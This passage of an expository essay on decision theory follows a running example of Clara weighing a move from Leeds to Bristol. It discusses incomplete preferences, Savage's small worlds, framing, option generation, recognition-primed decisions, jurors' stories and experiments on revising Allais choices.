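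Binmore does not count the weak effect as a triumph for expected utility because, he says, the theory seems to perform reasonably well only when researchers also screen out people who fail some other test of rationality.

### No settled ranking

Truman Bewley used a set of probability functions differently. In his model, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every function in her set. If neither option is better under every function, she has no preference and keeps what she already has. Suppose going to Bristol is better for Clara if the job has more than a 50% chance of suiting her, but she can only say that the chance is between 30% and 70%. Bewley's model predicts that she will stay in Leeds. Plenty of people do stay in jobs they can't decide whether to leave, though habit and the cost of moving would have the same effect.

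Someone like this violates completeness. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage all doubted that axiom. Savage acknowledged in 1954 that people sometimes feel an indecision they would hesitate to call indifference, but he guessed that a theory without completeness would prove "a blind alley", so he kept the axiom.

Indecision and indifference have different consequences. If Clara were exactly indifferent between the two jobs, an extra £100 a year in Bristol would make her prefer that job. If she is just as undecided after the raise, she was not indifferent, but a researcher who observes only what she does will miss this.

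Beliefs can be incomplete in the same way. Machina and Siniscalchi quote John Maynard Keynes, who thought that when we set out for a walk, rain is sometimes neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor as likely as not.

Without completeness, no single utility function can represent a person's preferences. A set of functions can, if she prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. When the functions disagree, the model makes no prediction unless the researcher adds a rule like Bewley's. Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, points out that a utility function may then exist only for some alternatives, possibly the simplest and most repetitive ones. This fits the evidence on snacks, which people have eaten often enough to know which they like. Clara may have no such function for moving to Bristol, which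 she has never done before.

### Savage's omelette

A person with several probability functions, or several utility functions, still has a full list of what might happen. The urn has three colours and everybody knows it. Savage discussed where such lists come from, using a domestic example that Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, quotes. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl when you offer to finish the omelette. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and you must either use it or waste it. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, set out the consequences:

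| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

LMU Munich's *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* assigns numbers to a version with a second bowl instead of a saucer. The egg has an 80% chance of being good. Using the same bowl has a utility of 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is rotten, while using a new bowl has a utility of 4 if it is good and 3 if it is rotten. Both options have an expected utility of 3.8 (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3), so almost any consideration left out of the table could decide the choice. The lecture mentions whether there is other food to eat, whether the washing-up liquid is running out,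 and whether a flatmate will do the dishes. The list of states is also incomplete, because neither one covers a sixth egg that is hard-boiled and left over from breakfast.

The omelette table is one of Savage's small worlds, which he said we make by neglecting some distinctions between states. Savage also described the opposite extreme, where we neglect none and a person has only one decision to make in her whole life, how to live, which she could in principle make once and for all (quoted in Modica 1991, *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*). He found this idea stimulating but "highly unrealistic".

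Savage also expressed the contrast with two proverbs, which his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). "Look before you leap" means planning in advance for whatever might happen, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving some things until later. Savage's theory is a formal version of the first proverb, which he thought nobody could follow fully, even when planning a picnic or playing chess.

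The arithmetic bears him out. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to every state. With 10 outcomes and 20 states, each state can have any of the 10 outcomes, so there are

$$10^{20} = 100{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

possible acts. Someone who considered a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. And 20 states is a small number, since five yes-or-no questions about Bristol already give 32.

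Clara doesn't need to consider all these acts to choose between two jobs, but Savage's theorem relies on her preferences over all of them, even the impossible ones. Gaifman and Liu proved that the theory needs far fewer impossible acts. If each option has a finite number of outcomes, only two outcomes of unequal value need to be available in every state. This makes the theory more realistic, but someone still has to list the states.

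### Why the world has to be small

Binmore thinks Savage meant his theory to apply only in small worlds. The axioms require consistent judgements, but people's first judgements are usually inconsistent. To make hers consistent, Clara would have to imagine every piece of news she might receive, ask herself what she would then believe, and adjust the answers until they fitted together, which Binmore calls "massaging". A single set of starting probabilities could summarise her beliefs only after she had done this, and Bayes' rule would then merely save her from remembering all the adjusted answers. In a world too large for this, something she never considered may happen and make her rethink the list of states itself. Binmore's main example is the credit crunch of 2007–08.

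On Bradley's (2015) reading in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Savage instead designed the theory for problems in which every outcome includes everything the person cares about, and then argued that she could apply it to a simplified problem that behaves enough like the full one. Bradley thus treats smallness as a compromise, whereas Binmore treats it as a condition for using the theory at all. Either way, people have to simplify a problem before they can use the theory, and the theory includes no method for doing so. Savage tried to say what makes a small world satisfactory but, as Modica notes, was unhappy with his answer because nobody could check it "without taking the grand world much too seriously".

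Herbert Simon came to a similar view from the study of problem solving. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he discussed an architect designing a house. At the start, the architect has no definite test of a good design and no list of possible designs. He deals with one part at a time, and each part, such as the heating, may be fairly well structured once he gets to it. His decisions about one part remind him of requirements he had not thought of. Simon concluded that problems hardly ever start out well structured, and become so only when someone prepares them for solving. He considered even chess, which has exact rules, ill structured over a whole game, because a player can't work through the possibilities and has to keep redefining what she is trying to do.

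### Learning of a new possibility

In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a model of what happens when a person learns of new options or outcomes. Each state in the model specifies which outcome each option would lead to, so two options and two outcomes give 2 × 2 = 4 states. Learning of a third outcome raises the number to 3 × 3 = 9, while learning of a third option instead raises it to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

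Their main rule is that a discovery leaves the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities unchanged. If $s$ and $t$ were both on the old list, and $P'$ gives the new probabilities, then

$$\frac{P'(s)}{P'(t)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(t)}.$$

Suppose Clara thinks the Bristol job has a 75% chance of suiting her and a 25% chance of disappointing her. Then she hears that the firm might close the Bristol office, which had never occurred to her. If she gives this a 20% chance, the rule divides the other 80% in the old ratio of three to one, which makes 60% for the job suiting her and 20% for it disappointing her.

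This prediction is testable, and in two experiments Christoph Becker and colleagues found no systematic departures from it. But the rule doesn't explain why the new possibility should get 20% rather than 2%, and it can't be used to predict what Clara will discover or when. It can also be poor advice. If the firm might close the office because its best clients are leaving, the news also makes the job more likely to disappoint her even if the office stays open, so the old ratio should change.

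Binmore proposes a more cautious approach, in which the person keeps her probabilities for the old events after a surprise and gives each new event only a range. The lower end is the probability of the largest old event that guarantees the new one, and the upper end is the probability of the smallest old event that includes it. If Clara already gave the firm a 20% chance of losing money, and it would close the office only if it lost money, the chance of closure is between 0 and 20%. Her ignorance about closure is much like her ignorance about the black balls in Ellsberg's urn. Binmore's model then uses an average of the two ends.

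George Shackle, an economist writing in the 1940s, wanted to do without probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi describe his example of four equally qualified candidates for a job. Each has a 25% chance, but nobody would be surprised if any one of them got it. If four more equally qualified candidates apply, each chance falls to 12.5%, but it still wouldn't be surprising if any one of the eight got the job. So a measure of surprise, unlike a probability, doesn't need to be revised each time another possible outcome is added.

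People may also suspect that their list of possible states is incomplete before they discover anything missing from it. Modica's model represents this suspicion by letting a person value an outcome differently from a plan that seems to guarantee it in every state she can think of. If she trusts her list completely, she values the two equally. If she doesn't, she values a plan for a good outcome a little less than the outcome itself, because something unforeseen could spoil it, and a plan for a bad outcome a little more, because something unforeseen could rescue her. Suppose an outcome worth 50 is her neutral point and she trusts her list three-quarters of the way. A plan that seems certain to bring an outcome worth 90 is then worth 50 + 0.75 × 40 = 80 to her, and one that seems certain to bring an outcome worth 10 is worth 50 − 0.75 × 40 = 20. The model represents how much she doubts her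 list but doesn't specify what is missing from it.

### Two framings of the move

In *Rational decision making (FT Summer School)*, the economist John Kay tells a possibly apocryphal story about a business school professor with a job offer from another institution. A colleague advised him to follow his own teaching by writing down the pros and cons, attaching weights and probabilities, and maximising his subjective expected utility. The professor replied, "Don't be silly. This decision is serious."

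If Clara follows the colleague's advice, she must first decide what to put in the table. Bradley holds that a problem usually has several acceptable framings. A good one includes the features that would change the choice, leaves out enough detail that the person can finish, and requires only judgements they can make. These aims conflict, and people can reasonably balance them differently.

Suppose staying in Leeds has a utility of 50, and Clara would give these utilities to life in Bristol if someone asked her about each combination:

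| | Makes friends (50%) | Does not make friends (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Job suits her (60%) | 80 | 40 |
| Job disappoints her (40%) | 40 | 10 |

Nobody does ask her, so she has to simplify. She could treat the move as a career decision. She would then consider whether the job will suit her and assume that her social life will stay much the same. On that view, going is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64, so she should go.

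Or she could treat it as a decision about where to live. She would then assume the job will be much like her present one and think about whether she will make friends. On that assumption, she rates Bristol at 60 if she makes friends and 20 if she doesn't. Going is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, so she should stay.

Her arithmetic is correct and her tastes are the same both times. The two framings would be guaranteed to agree only if each utility were a correct average over everything the framing leaves out, and she would need the larger table to work out those averages. If friends and job are independent, the larger table gives 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 46, so she should stay after all.

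But the larger table is still a small world. Suppose it occurs to Clara that she could move back to Leeds after a bad year, and that this would be worth 35. The 10 in the bottom corner becomes 35, which raises the value of going to 51, so she should go. These changes are all ordinary. In this example the recommendation depends much more on what she happens to include than on how she weighs it, and expected utility theory covers only the weighing.

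### What a wrong prediction refutes

Suppose a researcher uses the career framing and predicts that Clara will go, but she stays. Expected utility theory may be wrong about her, or she may have maximised expected utility while thinking about friends rather than her career. The researcher derived the prediction from the theory and a framing together, so its failure doesn't show which was wrong.

Laboratory experiments have a milder form of this problem. When people treated riskless problems as gambles, Bernheim and colleagues could catch the mistake by asking what each option paid, because there were only a few ways to misread the task. Nobody can list all the ways Clara might see her move.

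Bradley says that when a person can't fill in the table, the theory is "not false, but inapplicable". That is a fair position for Bradley, who wants to advise people and can offer other advice in such cases, but it is more awkward for someone who wants to describe human choice, because a theory gets no support from choices to which it doesn't apply. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the person's problem to that of a gambler in a game of chance. The analogy is close for someone with two written job offers and a good idea of both cities, but rather weak for Clara.

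One reply is that anyone who acts has implicitly settled on some framing. When Clara signs the contract, she has compared going to Bristol with some alternative and considered some possible consequences. On this view, the theory describes how she weighs those alternatives and consequences, and the researcher has to find out what they are.

This is partly right, since people rarely move house with nothing in mind. But Clara may sign because the offer expires on Friday, with half the table still blank. Her signature also fits more than one framing, because she should go if she considers only her career, and also if she considers her job, her friends and the chance of moving back. If the researcher infers the framing from the choice, the theory can never fail. Resource-rational models have the same problem when researchers set the cost of thinking after seeing how long people thought.

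To test the reply, researchers would have to learn how Clara frames the problem before she decides. They could ask her some weeks beforehand what she is considering and how likely and how desirable she finds each possibility, and then see whether her numbers predict what she does better than a plain count of pros and cons. Success would support the theory as an account of how she weighs things up, though it wouldn't explain why those options came to mind, which is a matter for studies of how people generate options. The questions would also need careful wording, because asking Clara whether she has thought of moving back after a year may well start her thinking of it, and in the example above that is enough to send her to Bristol.

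## How people handle open-ended problems

Before Clara can weigh her options, she has to think of them, work out what kind of situation she is in, and decide what she cares about. Psychologists have studied each of these steps, though mostly in people with very different problems, such as handball players, fire commanders and jurors.

### First ideas

In *Take The First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab studied how athletes come up with moves. Hepler describes the method in *Decision-Making in Sport* (2008). Eighty-five male handball players aged 13 to 18, from clubs in Germany and Brazil, watched 31 clips of attacks. Each clip froze after about ten seconds, while a player in the middle of the court had the ball. Participants named the first move that came to mind for that player, then any other suitable moves, and finally the one they thought best.

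Handball players in Johnson and Raab's study named an average of 2.3 possible moves per video clip, and handball experts rated the earlier ones more highly. The players chose the first move they had named in 60% of cases. Johnson and Raab suggest that practice strengthens the links in memory between a situation and the moves that work in it, so good moves come to mind first. They therefore recommend taking one of the first ideas when a task is familiar and nobody supplies the options.

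Someone who picked at random from lists averaging 2.3 moves would choose the first one at least 43% of the time, so the 60% is less impressive than it sounds. Hepler also points out that the players had no time limit for their first answer, and that slower first answers were better than quick ones. Some players may have silently compared a few moves before they spoke.

Hepler had 72 students with experience of competitive basketball write down their options under time pressure. They chose their first idea on 70% of trials, and, as in previous research, the ideas they had earlier were better. But choosing the first idea was associated with faster and more confident decisions, not better ones, and the results did not support the claim that people would have done better by stopping after one idea.

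Younger players behave similarly. In *A Developmental Perspective on Option Generation and Selection*, Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues tested 73 boys from a professional football academy four times, six months apart. The boys thought of just under two options per clip and tended to pick the first, though on 35% of trials it was the only one they had thought of. When they had 7.5 seconds instead of 30, they produced fewer but better options.

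Even in sport, the best players don't always act on their first impulse. *Elite Players Invest Additional Time for Making Better Embodied Choices* reports an experiment in which handball players responded with real movements. The elite players took longer than the amateurs and chose better.

Clara has weeks to decide and no training in changing jobs. *Option generation in decision making* (Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä, 2015) is closer to her case. The researchers gave 141 students six minutes for each of three problems: parking in a city centre, raising money for a children's charity and saving energy at home. The students wrote down as many solutions as they could, and trained raters scored each one. Students who listed more solutions had a higher score for their best solution but a lower average score.

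"Take the first" and "keep looking" can both be good advice. Suppose one student lists two ideas, rated 5 and 4, and another lists the same two plus three more, rated 6, 2 and 2. The second list has a lower average (3.8 against 4.5) but contains the best idea. It is better for someone who can recognise the best idea and worse for someone who picks more or less at random.

Scores on tests of memory, intelligence and verbal fluency barely predicted how many solutions a student would list. The number of uses a student could think of for objects such as a brick was a much better predictor, explaining a further 14–19% of the variation. This suggests that people invent some options as well as remembering others. Del Missier and colleagues also review studies in which people missed many of the best options, even when they had ample time or were rewarded for good ideas. Experienced mechanics also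 missed many of the best options when diagnosing faults in cars.

The number of options is hard to compare across these studies because researchers disagree about what an option is. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* finds at least four meanings in use. In one study, a police officer's thought that a suspect has a gun counted as an option, because it was relevant to the goal of preventing violence.

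### What comes to mind and what gets chosen

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people use two kinds of value, one after the other. The first is a rough average of how good an option has been in the past, and options with high averages come to mind first. The second is how good the option would be now, which people work out only for the few options they have thought of. Someone cooking for a vegetarian guest may think of steak, because steak is usually good, and reject it at once.

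The two kinds of value normally go together, so Morris and colleagues invented a situation that separates them. They asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected immediately, and rated each one. The results for the 185 people in the analysis were:

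| | Rated above the middle of the scale | Rated below it |
|---|---|---|
| Foods that came to mind, rated by general liking | 66% | 13% |
| Foods that came to mind, rated for that night | 49% | 33% |
| Foods that people chose, rated for that night | 85% | 3% |

People thought of foods they generally liked, then chose among them based on what would suit a sore mouth. A later version of the experiment suggested that general liking mattered more than how often people ate a food.

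One weakness of this experiment is that nobody knows which foods failed to come to mind. Morris and colleagues dealt with that by using the months of the year. People first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. May is the best answer, and the instructions made clear that the points were irrelevant. People were still slightly more likely to think of months that had been worth more. In the first of these experiments, with 324 people in the analysis, the odds of a 12-point month coming to mind were about 1.4 times those of a 1-point month. Among the months that did come to mind, points had no detectable effect on which one people chose.

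The habit of thinking of options they like is also hard for people to reverse. In another experiment, 387 people named either the dinner they would most want or the one they would least want. Those asked for the least wanted dinner were over six times as likely to think of one they liked as the other group was to think of one they disliked. The evidence is weaker for options that people have only known to bring losses. When every month made people lose points, the months with smaller losses were not significantly more likely to come to mind.

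All this explains how expected utility can describe the second stage well and miss the first. If $S$ is the set of options that come to mind, the chance that a person chooses option $a$ is

$$P(a) = \sum_{S \ni a} P(S)\,P(a \mid S).$$

Expected utility with choice noise models the last term, the choice from a given set, but not $P(S)$, the chance that $S$ is the set she thinks of.

Suppose a cook makes mushroom risotto for vegetarian guests 90% of the time when she thinks of it, but she thinks of it for only one such dinner in five. She therefore makes it for 18% of these dinners. A researcher who assumes that she considers every dish she knows will conclude that she doesn't much like risotto and assign it a low utility. That utility will fit her past dinners, but it will predict far too little risotto when a guest mentions the dish, because she will then make it 90% of the time.

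Researchers can extend a utility model by adding a first stage in which people recall options. *Retrieval-constrained valuation* (2021) presents a model of this kind, in which memory limits the options that people can value. When people had to name the options themselves, the model predicted new choices better than models based on value alone or memory alone, for several categories of goods. This is some of the best evidence on how people handle open-ended problems, because it compares the three models on the same choices. It also supports keeping a utility model for the second stage, in which people value the options they recalled.

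Thinking first of what usually works is a sensible way to save effort. Morris and colleagues simulated a person with 1,000 possible actions who needs one unit of time to evaluate an action and 25 to carry it out. Unless past value was a perfect guide to present value, she did best by considering between 2 and 12 actions. Real participants typically reported considering two to four. However, the simulations concern decisions that people make repeatedly, such as what to have for dinner. Morris and colleagues exclude once-in-a-lifetime choices such as where to go to university, and Clara likewise has no average value from past experience to guide her decision about moving to Bristol.

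### Recognising the situation

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, with 23 years' experience on average, about difficult fires they had fought. The interviewers identified 156 points in 32 incidents at which the commander could have acted differently. They had expected commanders to compare a favourite plan with one alternative. They found signs of the commander comparing options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, he had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what that type usually called for.

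Klein built these findings into the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander notices cues that match a kind of situation he knows.
2. The match brings a typical action to mind, along with what he should expect to happen next.
3. If he has time and any doubt, he imagines carrying the action out.
4. If it works in his imagination, he does it. If it nearly works, he adjusts it. If it fails, he moves on to the next action that comes to mind.

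In one of Klein's cases, a woman had fallen from a motorway bridge onto the supports of a road sign. The commander thought of lifting her with a particular harness, imagined the lift, and saw that it would strain her back. He thought of a strap and rejected it for a similar reason. Then he thought of a ladder belt, imagined buckling it around her, and gave the order. He had considered three options without comparing them with one another. When he imagined using the belt, he failed to foresee that it would be too big for her. She slipped out of it, but firefighters on a ladder below caught her.

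A person who takes the first workable plan only has to judge whether each plan is good enough as it comes to mind, without assigning it a utility. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. It can still lead to the choice that expected utility predicts, if the first workable plan is usually the best one. But if a better plan comes to mind after an adequate one, the person will already have acted on the adequate plan, and an expected-utility model that includes both will wrongly predict the better one.

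The interviews are weaker evidence than an experiment. The commanders were describing decisions from memory, and may well have forgotten an alternative they considered for two seconds in a burning building. Officers with poor judgement may also have left the service long before they reached 23 years. However, the interviewers had expected a different result, so they were unlikely to have steered the commanders towards this one.

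Recognition also has limits. In 2009 Klein wrote an article with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition. They agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only if the situation contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice to learn them. Fires often meet these conditions, but a move to another city hardly does, because few people move often enough to learn the cues, and Clara will never see how the year she didn't choose would have gone.

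### Explaining the evidence

Jurors face an unfamiliar problem, with two or more possible verdicts and a lot of evidence in no helpful order. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argued that jurors handle it by constructing a story. In a simple decision-theoretic account, a juror would instead revise the probability of guilt after each piece of evidence, then compare it with a threshold that reflects how bad it is to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty.

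In 1986, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie showed a film of a murder trial to people from a jury pool and had them talk through their decisions. The defendant, Johnson, had quarrelled in a bar with a man called Caldwell, who threatened him with a razor. Later that evening the two fought outside, and Johnson stabbed Caldwell to death with a fishing knife. People who convicted Johnson of murder tended to describe a humiliated man who fetched his knife and went back for revenge. People who acquitted him described a man who usually carried a knife and had to defend himself. Both groups filled in motives and intentions that no witness had stated.

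That alone doesn't show that the stories caused the verdicts, since a juror could decide first and produce the story as a justification. So in 1988 Pennington and Hastie changed how easy it was to build each story. A total of 130 students read the same evidence, arranged either in the order of events or in the order in which witnesses had given it. The table shows how many found the defendant guilty of murder:

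| | Defence evidence in story order | Defence evidence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution evidence in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution evidence in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Rearranging the same facts raised the conviction rate from 31% to 78%. A person who updated probabilities correctly would reach the same answer in any order, unless the order itself was informative. This is good evidence that stories affect verdicts. A defender of expected utility could still accept it, because the experiment doesn't rule out that the story determines the juror's probabilities and leaves the threshold for conviction unchanged.

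How researchers ask for judgements also matters. In later work, Pennington and Hastie found that people who gave a single judgement at the end showed the effect of story order, while those who rated their belief in guilt after each block of evidence did not. The second group adjusted a running estimate, roughly as they would under a probability model. Asking for frequent ratings may therefore produce the process that the experimenter is trying to detect.

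### Choosing by stories

Jurors use stories to explain what has already happened, but people can also use them to look ahead. In *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett defend conviction narrative theory, which describes how people do this under radical uncertainty, where nobody could calculate meaningful probabilities. According to the theory, a person first adopts a story that makes sense of her situation, often from fragments she has heard from other people. She uses its causes and effects to imagine what would follow if she acted. She goes ahead if the imagined future attracts her and does something else if it repels her.

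Clara might tell herself that her firm is stagnating, that people who leave such firms in time do well, and that her friend who went to Bristol thrived there. She imagines herself in that story and likes it. The story can keep her going through a lonely first winter, which a calculation made in September might not. But it can also stop her from noticing that the job is bad. Johnson and colleagues distinguish people who stay committed but open to new evidence from those who cling to the story until events force them to give it up.

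The article replies to 27 commentaries on the theory. Nearly all the commentators accepted that stories matter, but they disagreed about whether radical uncertainty exists. Some would treat it as ordinary risk. They see uncertainty as a matter of degree and think a person with little evidence relies more on the probabilities she started with. Clara's ignorance about Bristol would then mean that her probabilities are very spread out, and expected utility would still apply.

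Johnson and colleagues doubt that people have such starting probabilities. They quote Keynes, who thought there was no scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. They say that someone pressed for a number might make one up on the spot, but it would have little to do with how she acts. This claim can be tested, but in the article they mostly argue for it from examples.

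Better evidence that people choose by one story at a time comes from digitisation, a tendency to treat the likelier of two explanations as if it were certain. Suppose Clara thinks it 70% likely that the Bristol office is growing and 30% likely that it is shrinking. Her chance of promotion would be 50% in a growing office and 10% in a shrinking one, so her overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. If she digitises, she assumes the office is growing and puts her chance at 50%. Johnson, Merchant and Keil reported in 2020 that people reason in this way. A person who chooses by one story at a time would make this mistake, but so would someone who has probabilities and rounds them off to save effort.

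Other commentators thought the theory too broad, and one pair asked whether it was "a theory of everything or nothing". Johnson and colleagues compare it to a car, whose inventor deserves credit for combining the parts even though others invented the wheels. They also concede that it explains decisions without predicting them, because the story a person adopts depends on too many details of her life. The theory therefore can't be shown to beat expected utility at predicting choices. After Clara has decided, someone can always find a story that fits her choice, just as a researcher can always find a framing that fits it.

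### Finding out what one wants

People can also overlook some of their own goals. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them. In one study, business students listed what they wanted from an internship, then marked every objective that was relevant to them on a longer list the researchers had compiled. Across three studies, people had left out nearly half of the objectives they later marked, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of. The same thing happened in a case study at a technology company.

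A long list of suggested goals may partly create the concerns it appears to reveal, since few people will deny that they care about "opportunities to learn" once somebody has suggested it. But the high ratings are hard to dismiss entirely, and the goals people omit from their own lists matter for prediction. If Clara leaves living near her sister off her own list, a model built from that list will be wrong about her once a call from her sister reminds her of it.

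The problem goes deeper if people have no settled preferences to list. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. Students often chose the safer bet but asked for more money to sell the other, and 127 of the 173 did so in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A single ranking of the bets can't produce both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that setting a price draws attention to the prizes, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. On this account, people work out at least part of their preference while they answer.

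Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak found something similar in 2004 with a choice much like Clara's. People rated features of a job, such as the commute and the size of the office, and later chose between two offers that mixed good and bad features. One offer also had an attractive location. As people leaned towards that job, they rated its other features more favourably than they had at the start, and the rival's features less favourably. Expected utility treats preferences as inputs that determine the choice, but here the emerging choice changed the preferences. A researcher who measured these people's utilities just before they signed would predict their decisions very well, partly because the emerging decision had already shaped those utilities.

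Consistent choices don't prove that someone had a preference beforehand. In a 2003 experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, 55 business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid for wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Students with high numbers bid far more than students with low ones. Yet nearly everyone bid more for the better of two similar products, so each student's bids looked sensible on their own. Later attempts to repeat the result found much smaller effects, so arbitrary numbers probably don't usually have that much influence. Still, someone can rank a set of options consistently from a starting point she picked up a minute ago.

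These findings do not show that people invent all their preferences at the moment of choice. The evidence comes mainly from unfamiliar bets, hypothetical jobs and goods that people rarely price, so it is of little use for understanding choices between familiar snacks.

### Real decisions, one week later

Few researchers have compared any of these accounts with a utility model on the same decisions, and fewer still have used decisions that people were facing in their own lives. Banks and Gamblin (2022), in *Successful everyday decision making*, did both in three online experiments with 278, 230 and 205 participants. Each participant described a decision they had not yet made and named two options. The decisions ranged from what to have for dinner to whether to change jobs or adopt a cat.

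Banks and Gamblin collected information about the options in two ways. In the analytic method, people listed up to six factors that might make them prefer one option, then rated how good or bad each factor was and how likely it was under each option. In free association, they wrote down the first thoughts or images each option brought to mind and rated how good or bad those were. In the first experiment, each person used at most one method, and in the other two, everyone used both.

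Several rules can turn the analytic ratings into a score. Suppose Clara rates higher pay in Bristol at +3, with a likelihood of 6 out of 7, and seeing less of her sister at −2, with a likelihood of 7. Multiplying and adding, as in expected utility, gives 3 × 6 − 2 × 7 = 4. Adding the ratings and ignoring likelihood gives 1. A plain count of pros and cons gives 0. The table shows how many choices each rule classified correctly:

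| Rule | First experiment | Second | Third, intended choice | Third, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by likelihood and add | 69.6% | 67.8% | 63.4% | 55.4% |
| Add the ratings | 69.6% | 65.2% | 65.9% | 56.6% |
| Count pros and cons | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.9% | 54.3% |
| Free association | 72.4% | 69.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| Multiply and add, plus free association | – | 72.2% | 70.2% | 59.4% |
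| Always the first option named | 60.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% | 56.0% |

Multiplying by likelihood added almost nothing. One reason is that people mostly listed things they thought likely, so the likelihoods differed too little to matter. This repeats Dawes and Corrigan's finding that crude weights did as well as careful ones for experts. The last column shows that, a week later, the analytic scores did no better than assuming that everyone had taken the option they mentioned first. Free association did slightly better, and was the only single rule in the table whose ratings significantly predicted what people had done. Banks and Gamblin fitted the rules to the same choices they were classifying, so all these figures are probably a little too high.

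They also asked people after a week how successful they thought their decision had been. The analytic scores explained about 7% of the variation in the answers, free association explained 17%, and the two together explained 24%. So careful listing had some value, but it missed something that people's first thoughts contained. People who scored well on tests of numeracy or analytic thinking did not report better outcomes. Those who knew a lot about the decision did, and so did those whose decision was simple or one they made often, though simple or frequent decisions may go better however people make them.

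The comparison is not an entirely fair test of expected utility. The factors people list can overlap, and several can come true together, whereas expected utility requires outcomes that cannot occur together and whose probabilities add up to one. Listing factors may also have changed what people chose. In the first experiment, 67% of those who simply reflected on their decision took the first option they had named, compared with 53% of those who listed factors, although this difference could be due to chance. People also rated the success of their own decisions, and they tend to view choices they have already made favorably.

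Participants in these experiments also had to supply exactly two options, so the results show little about how people find options or when they stop looking. A week is long enough to judge a decision about dinner, but someone who had decided to move house might not have started packing by then.

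## Whether people change their choices on reflection

People tend to approve of decisions they have already made, but Leonard Savage is a famous exception. Over lunch at a 1952 conference in Paris, Maurice Allais showed him the two pairs of gambles, and Savage gave answers that violated his own theory. He still found those answers attractive afterwards, but when he pictured the gambles as numbered tickets, he saw that the tickets on which the two gambles in a pair differed offered the same choice in both pairs. He preferred the safer gamble on those tickets, so he switched to it in the second pair and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

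Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any different. The man then reflects that he "certainly would not spend $93.85 for a radio" if he already had the car (quoted in *The Noble Savage*, The Big Questions, 2010).

Researchers can show people that their choices violate an axiom and let them choose again. The violation looks like a mistake if people change their choices once they see the conflict, and more like a considered preference if they understand the conflict but keep their choices.

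### Arguing with people

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives decisions in which they were likely to violate several axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count this among the experiments in which people often revised their choices to fit the axioms. But the revisions don't show whether an executive had recognized a mistake or was just being polite.

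In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, 17 of 29 people made the Allais choices, which violate the independence axiom. People who had violated the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and people who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's answers. When everyone chose again, few changed their minds, and violating the axiom remained the most common response. The sample was small, though, and the money was imaginary.

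Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point to later experiments that paid people for their choices and reached a similar result. One of these had 147 participants:

| | Obeyed independence after the argument | Violated it after the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed it before | 54 | 33 |
| Violated it before | 32 | 28 |

Of the 60 people who violated independence at first, 32 switched to obeying it, and they seem to have corrected a mistake. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to violating it, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61.

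Random noise in people's choices could produce much of this movement. If everyone tossed a coin for each choice, half would violate independence the first time. If the violators tossed again, half would appear to have corrected their error, although nobody had learned anything. An experiment that lets only violators choose again will therefore make almost any axiom look persuasive.

Noise cannot fully explain the violations, because they became one-sided after people read the arguments. Beforehand, they were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse. Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and 11 showed the reverse. The design probably contributed, since nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern. Still, many people found Allais's reasoning at least as convincing as Savage's.

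### Choosing a rule before choosing gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce the pressure to agree with an expert by having people choose their own rules. They tested 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, as follows:

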